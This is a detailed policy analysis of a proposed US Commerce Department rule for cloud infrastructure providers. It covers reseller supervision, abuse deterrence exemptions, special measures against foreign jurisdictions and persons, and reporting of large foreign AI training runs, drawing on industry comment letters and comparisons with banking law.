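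BSA's main objection to reseller supervision was that providers can't see into a reseller's systems, and so can't tell whether it is making a good-faith effort. It asked Commerce to remove lack of good faith as a reason for closing an account. The proposed rule partly addresses this, because the duty to act begins when the provider receives evidence, and a complaint like the hospital's can arrive without any monitoring. Leaving such complaints unread would be risky, since Commerce's definition of knowledge covers willful avoidance of facts. BSA's objection is stronger on good faith itself, because one attack is weak evidence of a reseller's intentions, and the provider would have to infer them from how the reseller responded.

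### Who holds the customer's information?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce had misunderstood how companies resell cloud services. The company that owns the machines may have no reason to have the end customer's contact or payment details, because the reseller signs up the customer and collects the money. Resellers guard this information closely because a supplier that had it might sell to their customers directly. The coalition wanted Commerce to divide the duties more finely among the companies in a resale chain.

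The proposal already divides responsibility for verifying customers between providers and resellers to some extent. It defines a customer as someone who contracts with the provider, so the machine owner's customer is the reseller. Both US and foreign resellers would verify their own customers and keep the records. The proposal does not require resellers to routinely send their suppliers lists of verified customers.

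This reply answers most of the objection, but not all of it. The supplier would still receive the foreign reseller's customer count, a description of its markets and details of its unverified accounts, all of which a competitor would like to have. And once there was evidence of a problem, the supplier would almost certainly need to see some customer records to judge whether the reseller had fixed it. Commerce could have reduced the conflict by letting foreign resellers file their certifications directly with the government, or by having an independent auditor review the records.

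It is less clear how the proposed rule would apply to longer chains of resellers. The preamble defines a foreign reseller as someone who has an account with a US provider. If the Lisbon reseller sold capacity to a second reseller in Lagos, the Lagos company would be an ordinary customer under this definition, and nobody would have to verify its customers. The definition in the rule text doesn't specify which company the reseller's account must be with, so it might include the Lagos company. But then the Texas provider would have to supervise a business with which it has no contract.

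### Ending the contract

Commerce asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of dropping a reseller. For example, a provider might have a three-year contract to supply a reseller that doesn't let it leave if the reseller's CIP is defective. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, raised a similar problem with the AI reporting duties. It expected that providers would need to renegotiate existing contracts with foreign customers and resellers, which would disrupt business in the meantime.

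Commerce anticipated giving providers up to a year to implement the reseller requirements. That is probably enough time to add a termination clause to new contracts and those up for renewal. It helps less with a long contract that the reseller doesn't want to reopen, although the provider could point out that it would soon be unable to supply a reseller without a CIP.

Cases are harder when the provider is wrong about a reseller. Section 7.303 requires the provider to act on evidence that only "indicates" a failure, which may be misleading. The proposal doesn't protect a provider from a lawsuit by a reseller that had complied, and a foreign court might not accept an American regulation as an excuse for breaking the contract. Protecting providers that act in good faith would have solved part of this problem, at least in American courts, but it would also have made it even easier to drop a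 reseller.

### What Commerce left open

The text of the proposed regulations has no step for approving a CIP, though Commerce asked commenters whether it should receive and approve every one. Slack and colleagues wrote that the regulations would impose government review and approval of internal compliance measures. The confusion about approval is understandable, because Commerce wrote in the preamble that failing to seek annual "reauthorization" of a CIP would be a violation.

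Advance approval would have let the government decide whether a provider's methods were good enough before the provider used them. This would have largely answered the coalition's complaint about uncertainty, because a provider with an approved program would have known that its choice of documents and databases was acceptable. The provider would still have had to decide whether a particular passport looked genuine.

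The main drawback of reviewing CIPs would have been the time it took. If each review took 20 staff hours, the time Commerce allowed for a notification, reviewing 1,837 CIPs would have taken 36,740 hours, or about eighteen people working full time for a year. This estimate excludes foreign resellers. New companies might also have had to wait for a review before they could sell to foreigners.

Commerce also asked whether to require internal or third-party audits. The proposed rule already allows Commerce to request an audit after deciding that a provider is risky. A general requirement would also have covered providers that had given no cause for concern, and auditors could check individual files to see whether a provider had followed its own procedures. In an internal audit, the provider's own staff would still judge its work. An outside auditor would be more independent, but the government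 would gain influence only if it set the criteria or read the results.

The last open question was whether providers should have to submit red flags to Commerce or another agency. Under the proposed text, a provider with an ordinary CIP that saw a new account scanning thousands of addresses could decide for itself whether this was an attack or a security test. Mandatory submission would have let officials assess the activity themselves. If three companies each reported a minor oddity, the government could have noticed that the same person was behind all of them. Mandatory submission would have moved more judgment about individual customers to the government than approval or audits would. It would also have sent officials information about many customers who had done nothing wrong.

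Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that legal and reputational worries can discourage small companies from looking for malicious activity on their own systems. Sharing what they find with the government or other companies can increase their liability. Mandatory submission could have made small providers report the red flags they found, but it could not have made them search thoroughly. It might have made them more reluctant to look, because each red flag they found would have created another duty and another possible violation.

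## When could a provider use abuse detection instead of identity checks?

A provider could avoid most of the identity checks by persuading Commerce that it already had good ways of catching attackers. Section 7.306 would let the secretary of commerce exempt a provider that follows "security best practices" and runs an abuse deterrence program. The provider would monitor how customers use their accounts but would no longer have to verify who they are. The secretary could also exempt a provider's foreign reseller, or a type of account or customer.

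Abuse detection makes most sense as an alternative to identity checks when an attacker takes over someone else's account. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, a project page from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a robust criminal market for stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. A dentist in Lyon might pass every identity check when renting a server in March and forget about it by June. If a thief buys the password in September, the provider's records will still correctly name the dentist, and only the activity on the account could reveal the thief.

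### What the provider would decide

The program would need reasonable procedures for choosing, detecting and responding to red flags, and for keeping the program up to date and running it from day to day. The text suggests sources of red flags, such as the provider's own past incidents, unrepaired vulnerabilities and warnings from others. It also suggests broad categories, including suspicious identity information, unusual account activity and complaints from victims or the police. It doesn't name any specific pattern that every provider must look for, so one company might flag any server that scans a thousand addresses in an hour, while another that sells mainly to security testers might set the limit far higher.

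The provider would also choose how to respond. It could monitor the account, contact the customer, change the passwords or reopen the account under a new number. It could refuse a new account, close or suspend an existing one, accept only trusted payment methods or notify law enforcement. It could also decide that the circumstances called for a different response or none.

Suppose the dentist's server suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks. The provider could suspend it at once, phone the dentist, or watch it for a few days. It could also conclude that the dentist has hired a security tester, and do nothing. The response has to be appropriate, but section 7.306 does not require the provider to record its reasons or tell Commerce what it did.

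An abuse deterrence program would give a provider wider judgment over customers' conduct than anything else in the proposal. An ordinary CIP requires the provider to judge only the customer's identity, but under an abuse deterrence program the provider would decide what counts as suspicious, how hard to look for it and what should happen to the customer. The company's board or a senior manager would have to approve the program and stay involved in running it.

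An exemption would mainly hurt investigators. Section 7.302 includes the duty to keep identity records, so an exempt provider could stop keeping them. If its program then missed an attack, investigators might find little more than an email address and a payment method, which is the problem that prompted the proposal. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested better event logs as a possible best practice. Logs help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they don't necessarily identify the attacker.

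### The identity-theft rule it resembles

Much of section 7.306 closely follows the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Red Flags Rule, which requires certain lenders and other financial companies to look for signs of identity theft. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identity Theft Rules* (2007), a red flag is a "pattern, practice, or specific activity" that indicates possible identity theft. Commerce's definition is the same but substitutes malicious cyber activity for identity theft. Both rules list nine possible responses in nearly the same order, but Commerce replaced the FTC's entry about not collecting or selling a customer's debt with one about trusted payment methods.

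Commerce does not appear to have acknowledged the model. The preamble's discussion of exemptions doesn't mention the FTC, and elsewhere Commerce wrote only that its proposal did not duplicate or conflict with any federal rule.

Borrowing a tested rule is fine, but the FTC's rule was written for a different problem. It mostly protects customers from impostors. A new password or account number locks an impostor out, which would help the dentist. But if the customer opened the account to attack other people, the provider would be sending the new password to the attacker.

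Commerce also left out some of the most helpful parts of the FTC's guidelines. The guidelines call for responses "commensurate with the degree of risk posed" and give 26 examples of red flags, such as an identity card that looks altered or a long-inactive account that comes back into use, while Commerce gave only categories. The guidelines also treat checking a new customer's identity as one way to detect red flags, and refer companies to the customer identification rules for banks, whereas Commerce offered detection as a substitute for identity checks.

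The FTC's rule requires the companies it covers to have a program, but they don't need the agency's approval before using it. Commerce would let a provider choose whether to have a program, but would grant an exemption only after the secretary had judged the program good enough.

### What the government would keep

To apply, a provider would send Commerce a written description of its program. The secretary could ask for more information and would have to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, as well as the director of national intelligence. The secretary would then consider five factors:

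- whether the program's size and complexity suit the provider's products
- whether its ability to deter, detect and respond to red flags is "sufficiently robust"
- whether the provider oversees its resellers effectively
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic information
- whether it takes part in an industry consortium for sharing and analyzing data about attacks

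The text does not weight these factors or set a deadline for a decision. Even a provider that did well on all five would have no right to an exemption, because the secretary "may" grant one but is not required to.

The law enforcement factor could pressure providers to give up some of their customers' privacy to get the exemption. The proposal calls cooperation with law enforcement voluntary and limits it to what other laws allow. But a provider that lawfully insists on a court order before releasing a customer's data might look less cooperative than one that releases it on request.

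An exempt provider would have to update its program as threats changed, tell Commerce about significant changes and file a notice every year. It would also have to require the same of its foreign resellers. Commerce could revoke the exemption "at any time", including to impose a special measure.

No exemption would excuse a provider from the reports on AI training in section 7.308, which must include the foreign customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners. A provider that rents out large clusters would therefore still need a way to identify foreign customers who might train a large model on them, even if it had stopped checking everyone else.

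The proposal is inconsistent about what else an exempt provider could ignore.

| Passage | Sections that an exemption could waive |
|---|---|
| 7.306(a) | All except 7.308 and 7.309 |
| 7.306(b) | 7.302 and 7.304 |
| 7.306(e) | 7.302, 7.304 and 7.305 |
| Preamble | 7.302 through 7.305 |

The important difference concerns section 7.305, which covers compliance assessments. Under paragraph (b), Commerce could still assess an exempt provider. Section 7.305 also requires every provider to maintain a written CIP, so an exempt provider would have to keep the program the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary.

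Paragraph (e) avoids that absurd result by waiving all of section 7.305. Commerce would then not assess the providers that had the most freedom to judge their customers, and would depend largely on the annual notices those providers wrote about themselves. Commerce could have solved both problems by keeping the assessments and applying them to the abuse deterrence program.

### A consortium to spot what one company can't

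An attacker who rents one server from each of five companies may look harmless to all of them. Commerce hoped that a consortium of providers would find such patterns through "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", which lets companies analyze their data together while revealing as little as possible about individuals. The consortium would also share tools and expertise with smaller providers. Section 7.306 describes these tasks but doesn't name an organization to perform them or provide funding.

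A year later, *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, recommended federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own data and passes on changes to the model instead of customer records. Microsoft provided some of the report's funding, and its working group came mainly from the cloud industry.

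Under their plan, the consortium would begin with American providers of all sizes and later admit reputable foreign providers and prominent cybersecurity firms. They advised against making government agencies standing members. Companies would therefore decide together which signs indicate an attack, and the secretary would decide how much credit to give a member that applied for an exemption.

Resellers fit poorly into this arrangement. Kelly and Saade noted that resellers typically hold their customers' subscriber information but can't see what those customers do on the machines. A reseller that wanted an exemption would presumably have to rely on its supplier to detect abuse.

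The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked that a provider's exemption cover all resellers of its products. Section 7.306 would instead require a separate finding for each foreign reseller. The coalition's request seems reasonable where the provider monitors the machines and can itself suspend the reseller's customers.

### Could a provider rely on the exemption?

*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, gave the fullest defense of abuse deterrence programs. The institute wanted Commerce to make abuse deterrence the default instead of identity checks. It thought identity checks would only inconvenience sophisticated state attackers, who could recruit Americans as front customers or invent American identities and sign up through a US internet address. Providers might then trust these supposed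 Americans too much. The institute also expected that treating foreigners differently would make American companies look bad abroad.

The institute thought cloud companies in allied countries might voluntarily join a consortium if it proved useful. These arguments are plausible, but the letter includes no measurements of how well abuse detection works. The institute asked for three changes that would make the exemption usable.

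The institute wanted Commerce to pause the deadline for the CIP requirement while a provider tried in good faith to set up an abuse deterrence program. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule. Suppose it had issued that rule on 1 January, and a provider had spent eight months building a program before applying on 1 September. If Commerce refused on 1 December, the provider would have one month left to build a CIP. Under the institute's plan, it would have a full year from the refusal. A few providers might file weak applications to gain time, but Commerce could have limited the length of the pause.

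The institute also asked for minimum elements or best practices that Commerce would use to judge applications. The proposal does list elements, but it doesn't explain how good each one has to be. Commerce itself asked commenters whether suitable best practices existed, so it was offering to exempt providers for following practices it had not yet identified.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a similar complaint and asked for examples of red flags, effective reseller arrangements and acceptable joint efforts. It wanted best practices to come before any identity rule, and cited the president's telecommunications advisory committee in support. It also asked Commerce to confirm that a program has to cover only a provider's IaaS products. The proposed rule already supports that reading, because it defines an account as a relationship for supplying IaaS.

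The coalition argued that an abuse detection program could be more burdensome than a CIP, partly because the red flags include suspicious identity information, which seems to imply that providers would collect such information anyway. This reads too much into the list, which gives only examples, introduced by "such as". A provider could look for a suspicious email address or payment card without asking for a passport. The coalition's broader complaint about cost is stronger. Commerce said the exemption would reduce the burden on providers, but in its cost analysis it assumed that every company would build a CIP and never estimated the cost of the alternative.

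Revocation was the most serious problem. The institute pointed out that a provider that lost its exemption would suddenly be breaking the rule because it had no CIP. It asked for due process, including a reasonable chance to fix shortcomings. The coalition wanted stated grounds for revocation, a procedure and an appeal, as well as a timetable for deciding applications. It wrote that without such details, the benefits of the exemption "seem more illusory than real".

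The text supports them on revocation. A provider with a defective CIP would be told what was wrong and given time to fix it, but section 7.306 guarantees neither to a provider with a defective abuse deterrence program. A court might overturn an arbitrary revocation, but the provider would have to sue, and would probably have to start checking identities in the meantime.

How much the risk of revocation matters depends on what the provider has to spend. Large cloud companies already run fraud and abuse detection for their own reasons, so they might need to do little more than document it, and they would keep its benefits after a revocation. A small provider might have to start from nothing. If it spent $500,000 on a detection program that saved it $200,000 a year in identity checks, it would need two and a half years to recover the money. If the exemption were revoked after one year, the provider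 would be $300,000 behind and would still have to build a customer identification program (CIP). For that provider, the exemption would be a poor investment unless it wanted the detection system anyway.

Commerce had considered a more predictable arrangement in 2021, when it asked in its advance notice whether exemptions should expire after a limited time unless renewed, and whether an independent third party should verify that a provider followed best practices. Providers could have planned more easily around an exemption guaranteed for three years than around an indefinite one that could end at any time. Commerce could still have kept the power to suspend an exemption without notice in an emergency, while giving providers notice and time to fix problems in all other cases.

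## Which customers could the government itself restrict?

A suspected attacker turned away by one provider could quickly sign up with another. Only the government could make every American provider refuse the same customer. Section 7.307 would have let the secretary of commerce do this through the two special measures in the president's 2021 order. One measure prohibits or restricts the accounts of foreign persons in a jurisdiction, and the other does the same for a particular foreign person.

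### Restricting a place or a person

To impose the first measure, the secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that a "significant number" of foreign persons in the jurisdiction resell US IaaS that attackers use, or rent it themselves for attacks. The measure depends on where customers are, and their nationality matters only if they are American. It would cover a French engineer living in the jurisdiction, but not a local citizen who had moved to France. It would also cover hospitals and universities there, even if they had never attacked anyone.

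The text doesn't explain what makes a number significant, or whether Commerce should compare it with the number of legitimate customers. A large country with mostly honest businesses could easily have more attackers than a small one where most hosting companies knowingly serve criminals. Commerce could limit the harm to legitimate customers by restricting only part of a country, because its definition of a foreign jurisdiction includes regions and subnational territories.

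The second measure would cover accounts that involve a named individual or company. It requires a pattern of conduct, so a single incident shouldn't be enough. But a reseller could meet that requirement without knowing about the attacks, and a large one might show a pattern even if it checked every customer.

The wording of the jurisdiction measure has a gap. The secretary could make a finding against a country because many people there rent servers directly for attacks, but the paragraph describing the measure mentions only countries where many people resell servers. Executive Order 13984 has the same gap, so Commerce probably copied it.

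### How the secretary would decide

The secretary could begin an evaluation without a request, or after a referral from another agency or a provider. A provider that made a referral would have no right to an investigation or an answer.

For a jurisdiction, the secretary would consider how far it is a source of attacks and whether attackers have obtained US IaaS from sellers there. The secretary would also consider whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with it (an agreement to help with each other's criminal investigations) and how well requests for information have worked in practice. For a particular person, the factors are:

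- how far the person uses US IaaS to conduct or support attacks
- how far others use the person's US IaaS products for attacks
- how far those products serve legitimate businesses
- whether something milder than a special measure would be enough

The secretary would have to consult the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and homeland security, as well as the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, but none of them could veto a measure.

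In choosing a measure, the secretary would weigh the costs and competitive disadvantage for American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effects on national security, foreign policy and police investigations. The president's order listed these factors, and Commerce added supply chains and public health and safety. To help an investigation, the government could leave an attacker's account open and watch it. A provider that noticed the same attacker might close the account without knowing that the government was watching.

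The secretary would then issue an unclassified written determination summarizing the evaluation and notify one committee in each house of Congress within ten days. The summary can leave out secret evidence, which may be the most important part. Under Section 7.307, the target would get no advance notice, no chance to reply and no way to ask for removal. A provider facing a civil penalty, by contrast, would have 30 days to object.

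### Thirty days or 180?

The proposed rule's preamble and regulatory text give different start dates for a measure. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. Under the regulatory text, the measure takes effect as soon as the secretary issues the determination, but no provider has to act on it for 180 days. *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives only the 30-day version.

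A measure would also expire 365 days after the determination unless Commerce published an extension. If providers could ignore a measure for the first 180 days, it would bind them for only 185 days.

The long delay looks like a drafting mistake. The president's order bars special measures for the first 180 days after Commerce issues its final identity rule, which would have given the industry a single period to prepare. Commerce's proposal instead applies the delay after every determination.

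This would badly weaken a measure against attackers who, according to the preamble, quickly move to new servers. They couldn't escape the measure by changing servers, because it applies to the person. But an attacker who read the determination would have six months to set up a front company or buy someone else's verified account, and even 30 days would probably be enough.

A delay gives a reseller's honest customers the time they need to move their data. But Commerce could have banned new accounts immediately and allowed a transition period for existing ones.

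A measure against a named person also depends on the identity checks in section 7.302, because a provider can't refuse someone it doesn't recognize. This may be why Commerce wanted the power to revoke a provider's exemption from those checks in order to impose a special measure.

### A hosting company in Montevideo

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a hosting company in Montevideo rented servers from three American providers and resold them to 600 customers. Over four months, one provider traces nine attacks to the host. Each time, the host promises to investigate but does nothing. On 3 February the provider refers the host to Commerce.

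The provider might also have to drop the host under section 7.303. The host would still have two suppliers, and could look for another.

The other two providers tell Commerce about 14 more attacks. The FBI knows that the host's owner advertises on a criminal forum, promising to ignore complaints. None of the three providers could have gathered all this information. The secretary must still consider the host's legitimate customers, perhaps 550 of them, and whether it would be enough to let the host keep its accounts on condition that it verifies all its customers. Because of the advertisements, the secretary chooses a prohibition and issues the determination on 2 June.

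| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | The secretary issues the determination; under the text, the measure begins |
| 5 June | The Federal Register publishes it |
| 12 June | Last day to notify Congress |
| 5 July | The measure takes effect according to the preamble |
| 29 November | First day on which the text requires providers to act |
| 1 June 2026 | The measure expires unless Commerce has extended it |

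Once the prohibition binds them, all American providers must refuse the host, even those that have never received a complaint about it. If the owner starts a new company in Asunción, the prohibition clearly covers that company's account only if the secretary named the owner as well as the host.

If the secretary had instead decided the evidence was too weak, each provider could still have refused the host on its own judgment, because Section 7.307 doesn't give anyone a right to an account. The government's decision matters most when providers disagree about a customer, or when some would rather keep the revenue.

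It is less clear what would happen if the owner became an ordinary customer of another foreign reseller. The prohibition covers accounts that "involve" the named person, which might include that reseller's account. The American provider might then violate the order without knowing that the owner was the reseller's customer.

### The banking law behind the measures

The special measures closely follow section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Section 311 lets the Treasury act against foreign banks and jurisdictions it finds to be of "primary money laundering concern". Its strongest measure can cut a foreign bank off from correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to make payments for their own customers. An American bank may know little about those customers, just as a provider may know little about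 a foreign reseller's customers.

The president's order uses the same "reasonable grounds" standard and almost the same factors on legal assistance treaties and competitive disadvantage. Commerce evidently also drew directly on the statute. The ten-day notice to Congress appears in section 311 but not in the order, and a heading in section 7.307 refers to a "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", a term the proposal uses nowhere else.

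| Point | Section 311 | Executive Order 13984 | Section 7.307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Four on records and identification; a fifth prohibiting or restricting accounts | Prohibiting or restricting accounts | Same as the order |
| How the government closes accounts | Only by regulation | Finding by the secretary, under regulations | Written determination by the secretary |
| Time limit | 120 days for orders imposing the first four measures, unless a rule follows | None | 365 days, unless extended |
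| Notice to Congress | Within 10 days | None | Within 10 days |

Commerce had less need for the four milder measures, because it proposed to require identity checks and records for all foreign customers. But its jurisdiction measure would reach much further than the Treasury's account prohibition. Under Section 311, the Treasury can close the accounts that foreign banks hold in the United States, but it can't forbid everyone in a country to open an ordinary account at an American bank. Section 7.307 would let Commerce bar every foreign person in a country from American IaaS.

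The proposed rule would also have let Commerce act more quickly than the Treasury, by imposing any special measure by order. To close correspondent accounts under section 311, the Treasury has to issue a regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking comments. Congress has since allowed the Treasury to act by order in some cases. A 2021 provision reproduced in the U.S. Code covers Russian illicit finance, and the U.S. Code's *Designation of transactions of sanctioned persons as of primary money laundering concern* covers opioid trafficking.

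Section 311 also lets the Treasury show classified evidence to a court in private. Section 7.307 doesn't mention court evidence, though IEEPA, the emergency powers law the proposal is based on, has a provision like Section 311's.

The president's order is more careful than section 311 in one respect, since it requires the commerce secretary to consider whether a milder action would be enough before restricting a particular person. But section 311 also requires the Treasury to consider whether other countries are taking similar action, which matters a great deal for cloud services. Neither the order nor section 7.307 specifically requires the commerce secretary to consider whether an excluded customer could rent a server from a European or Chinese company instead.

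### Would the measures drive away customers without stopping attackers?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, was among the commenters who warned in 2021 that special measures would make American companies lose foreign business. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) argued that foreign customers already worried about American officials gaining access to their data, and that a broad power over their accounts would add to that worry. It also said the timing was bad because the United States and the European Union were negotiating a new agreement on data transfers.

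ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) repeated this passage almost word for word, although the EU had approved the new agreement in July 2023. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, made a similar prediction about the identity checks. Neither NetChoice nor ITIF's 2021 letter estimated how many customers would leave.

The concern seems more serious for the jurisdiction measure. A company in São Paulo can make sure it doesn't attack anyone, but it can't control what other people in Brazil do. If it thought there was even a small chance of losing its servers because of them, it might prefer a provider outside the United States.

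Commerce's main answer was to require the secretary to weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business before choosing a measure. ITIF pointed out that these factors appear to let the secretary delay a measure indefinitely. That makes a sweeping restriction less likely, but foreign customers can't rely on it because a later secretary could weigh the same factors differently.

Other commenters in 2021 doubted that the measures would work. ITIF listed ways around identity checks, such as shell companies and verified accounts bought from criminals, that would also help attackers evade a special measure. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. A ban on opening accounts does little to stop attackers who are already using their victims' accounts.

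CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from a research center at Georgetown University, noted that attackers could avoid identity checks by using foreign providers, over which Commerce has no jurisdiction. They could avoid special measures the same way, but driving them off American servers would still have some value. Mayer Brown noted that attackers may choose American infrastructure because it is reliable and attracts less suspicion, and because US law regulates surveillance of it differently. An attacker who had to use a less trusted foreign server might be easier to notice.

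Commerce hardly answered the doubts about effectiveness. Its Bureau of Industry and Security replied to the 2021 comments on special measures in one sentence, saying it had looked at the Treasury's sanctions procedures and tried to limit costs while meeting the order's requirements.

Commenters also asked Commerce to use powers the government already had, including sanctions. ITIF thought special measures were probably unnecessary because Commerce could already restrict cloud exports through export controls and its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. ITIF overstated what the list could do in 2021, because export controls mainly cover goods, software and technology, and it was far from clear that they covered renting time on a server in the US.

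Special measures overlap more with sanctions. Since 2015, the Treasury has been able to freeze the property of people behind significant cyberattacks, and Americans generally can't do business with anyone sanctioned this way. Sanctions would usually be the better choice against a known attacker, because they normally take effect at once and cover much more than cloud accounts. A special measure would be more useful against a careless reseller with many honest customers, because Commerce could let the reseller stay in business if it verified its customers.

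## Who decided which foreign AI training runs had to be reported?

Under section 7.308, Commerce would have decided which AI models were dangerous enough to report, and each provider would have decided whether a foreign customer might be training one. The section would have applied to "covered transactions", which are deals by or for a foreign person that result or "could result" in the training of a large AI model with abilities that "could be used" for cyberattacks. A provider would have had to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it, but would not have had to refuse the customer, delay the work or wait for Commerce to reply.

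### Which models count

Under the definition in section 7.301, a model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and have capabilities that could help with an attack or automate part of one. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) that is good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to perform them well. The listed harmful uses include finding software vulnerabilities, controlling hacked machines remotely, spreading misinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access).

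Under the definition, a model also "shall be considered" to qualify if it meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish later in interpretive rules. Agencies use interpretive rules to explain what their regulations mean, usually without asking for comments first. Commenters disputed whether Commerce could lawfully use them to set binding conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that one condition might be the amount of computing used to pre-train the model.

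In the preamble, Commerce called its future determination a "binding interpretation", which suggests that providers could ignore any model that did not meet the conditions. But under the regulatory text, a model qualifies if it meets the conditions, and the text does not include the words "only if". A cautious provider might therefore still worry about a model that fell just short of the published conditions but could obviously help an attacker.

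The proposal gives four examples of covered transactions:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign company, partly in the form of computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to use them to train such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The specifications fall short at first, but changes during training, or "new insights about the model's capabilities", suggest that the finished model will meet the conditions.
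- A US company trains such a model for a foreign company on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report it.

The third example means that a provider can't decide just once, at signing. It is also a little puzzling, because if the conditions were purely numerical, such as a count of operations, new insights about the model's capabilities wouldn't change whether the model met them. Commerce may have wanted to leave room for conditions based on performance, which would have required the provider to judge what a half-trained model could do.

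In three of the examples, the US company either has the specifications or does the training itself. In the second example, it has some reason to know what the customer intends. None of the examples covers the most common case in this business, in which a foreign customer rents machines, installs its own software and tells the provider nothing about it.

### Knowing that something could happen

Commerce took its definition of knowledge from export controls. A provider knows a fact if it is sure of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Commerce could infer that awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who asks a customer not to send the training plan, because the company would then have to report it, still has knowledge under this definition. But the definition doesn't clearly require a provider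 with no grounds for suspicion to investigate.

The preamble may set a stricter standard. In discussing penalties, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a provider would commit a violation by failing to report a transaction it "knows or should know" of, which could include a provider that was merely careless.

The words "could result" create a larger problem. Suppose a company in Seoul contracts to rent 100,000 AI chips from a provider in Oregon for 30 days, and says it will use them to run a chatbot it has already trained. The provider believes this but knows the same chips could train a very large model. On a literal reading, it therefore knows of a covered transaction and must report it. The preamble supports that reading, since it describes the duty as applying to deals that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model.

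The four examples suggest a narrower reading, in which the provider needs some reason to think the customer is training a large model or plans to. This seems closer to what Commerce wanted, but the literal reading would have been easier to follow, because a provider can count the chips in a contract much more reliably than it can judge whether a customer is telling the truth about a chatbot.

Commerce asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a model that met the conditions. If renting a certain amount of computing had been one of them, Commerce would have largely decided in advance which training runs had to be reported.

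### Fifteen days to report

A provider would have 15 calendar days to file a report, starting from the covered transaction "occurring" or from the provider's knowledge of it. The proposed rule doesn't specify which date applies when they differ. The later date makes more sense, since a provider has no duty to report a transaction it doesn't know about.

If the Seoul company disclosed a plan to train a large model when it signed, the report would be due on 16 May, before the company had used any chips. If the provider discovered the training on 10 June, the report would be due on 25 June, five days before the rental ended.

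A foreign reseller would also have 15 days to report to its American supplier. The supplier would then have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the covered transaction, and the text setting this deadline doesn't mention knowledge. If a reseller signed the Seoul contract on 1 May and discovered the training on 10 June, its supplier's deadline would already have passed on 31 May. Commerce presumably didn't intend to require reports about training that nobody yet knew about.

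Besides much the same customer details that a provider collects for its CIP, the report would describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip
- policies for storing and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy the model
- any security incident in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code, or caused other major damage

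The list omits the model's purpose, its training data and the results of any tests of its ability to attack computers. Commerce would learn more from it about whether a thief could steal the model than about what the customer wanted to do with it. Commerce could ask about the customer's plans in a follow-up request, which may cover any "activities or risks" that raise national security concerns. The provider would have 15 days to answer.

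Some of these answers would have to come from the customer. A provider knows which chips it rented out and when, but has no particular reason to know about a break-in at the customer's office three years earlier. Section 7.308 doesn't require the customer to answer, yet the provider would have to certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". If the provider learned of a mistake, it would have another 15 days to correct it.

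Commerce could not use section 7.308 to stop the training, though it could refer the transaction to its existing technology review. Special measures would be poorly suited to the case, because they depend on American infrastructure being used for attacks, and the customer might never have attacked anyone. Any government judgment about the customer would therefore come after the report, and perhaps after the training had finished.

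### The arithmetic of the interim threshold

Until Commerce set its own conditions, the best available guide was the interim test in the 2023 AI order. It covered training runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a fast cluster in a single data center with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The Federal Register text doesn't say "at least" before the last figure, but it must mean that, because otherwise a bigger cluster would be exempt.

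An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the 100,000 in the Seoul company's order have a theoretical maximum of about 10^20 operations per second. At full speed they would reach the threshold in about 11.6 days, but real training is slower because chips sit idle until data or results from other chips arrive. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

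A 30-day rental would therefore cross the threshold at 40 percent utilization, with 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but not at 35 percent, with 0.91 × 10^26. The provider would have to predict how efficient the customer's software would be. It could avoid this by reporting any rental that might cross the threshold, which is another practical argument for reading "could result" literally.

A customer could also avoid the interim test, and therefore the report, with only a short delay. With 90,000 chips instead of 100,000, the cluster would fall below 10^20 operations per second, and the same training would take about 32 days at 40 percent utilization, which is three days longer.

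Even a cluster's capacity is open to argument, because the order doesn't specify a precision. The same chips can do about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so 50,000 of them would reach 10^20 only at the lower precision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have already trained large language models at 8 bits, and that precision is therefore an unreliable way to tell training from other work.

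### Can a provider see training?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that IaaS providers cannot monitor what customers run, so they have "no way of knowing" when someone is training a model. It added that even if a provider could see the software, it probably wouldn't employ anyone who could tell whether the software met the technical conditions.

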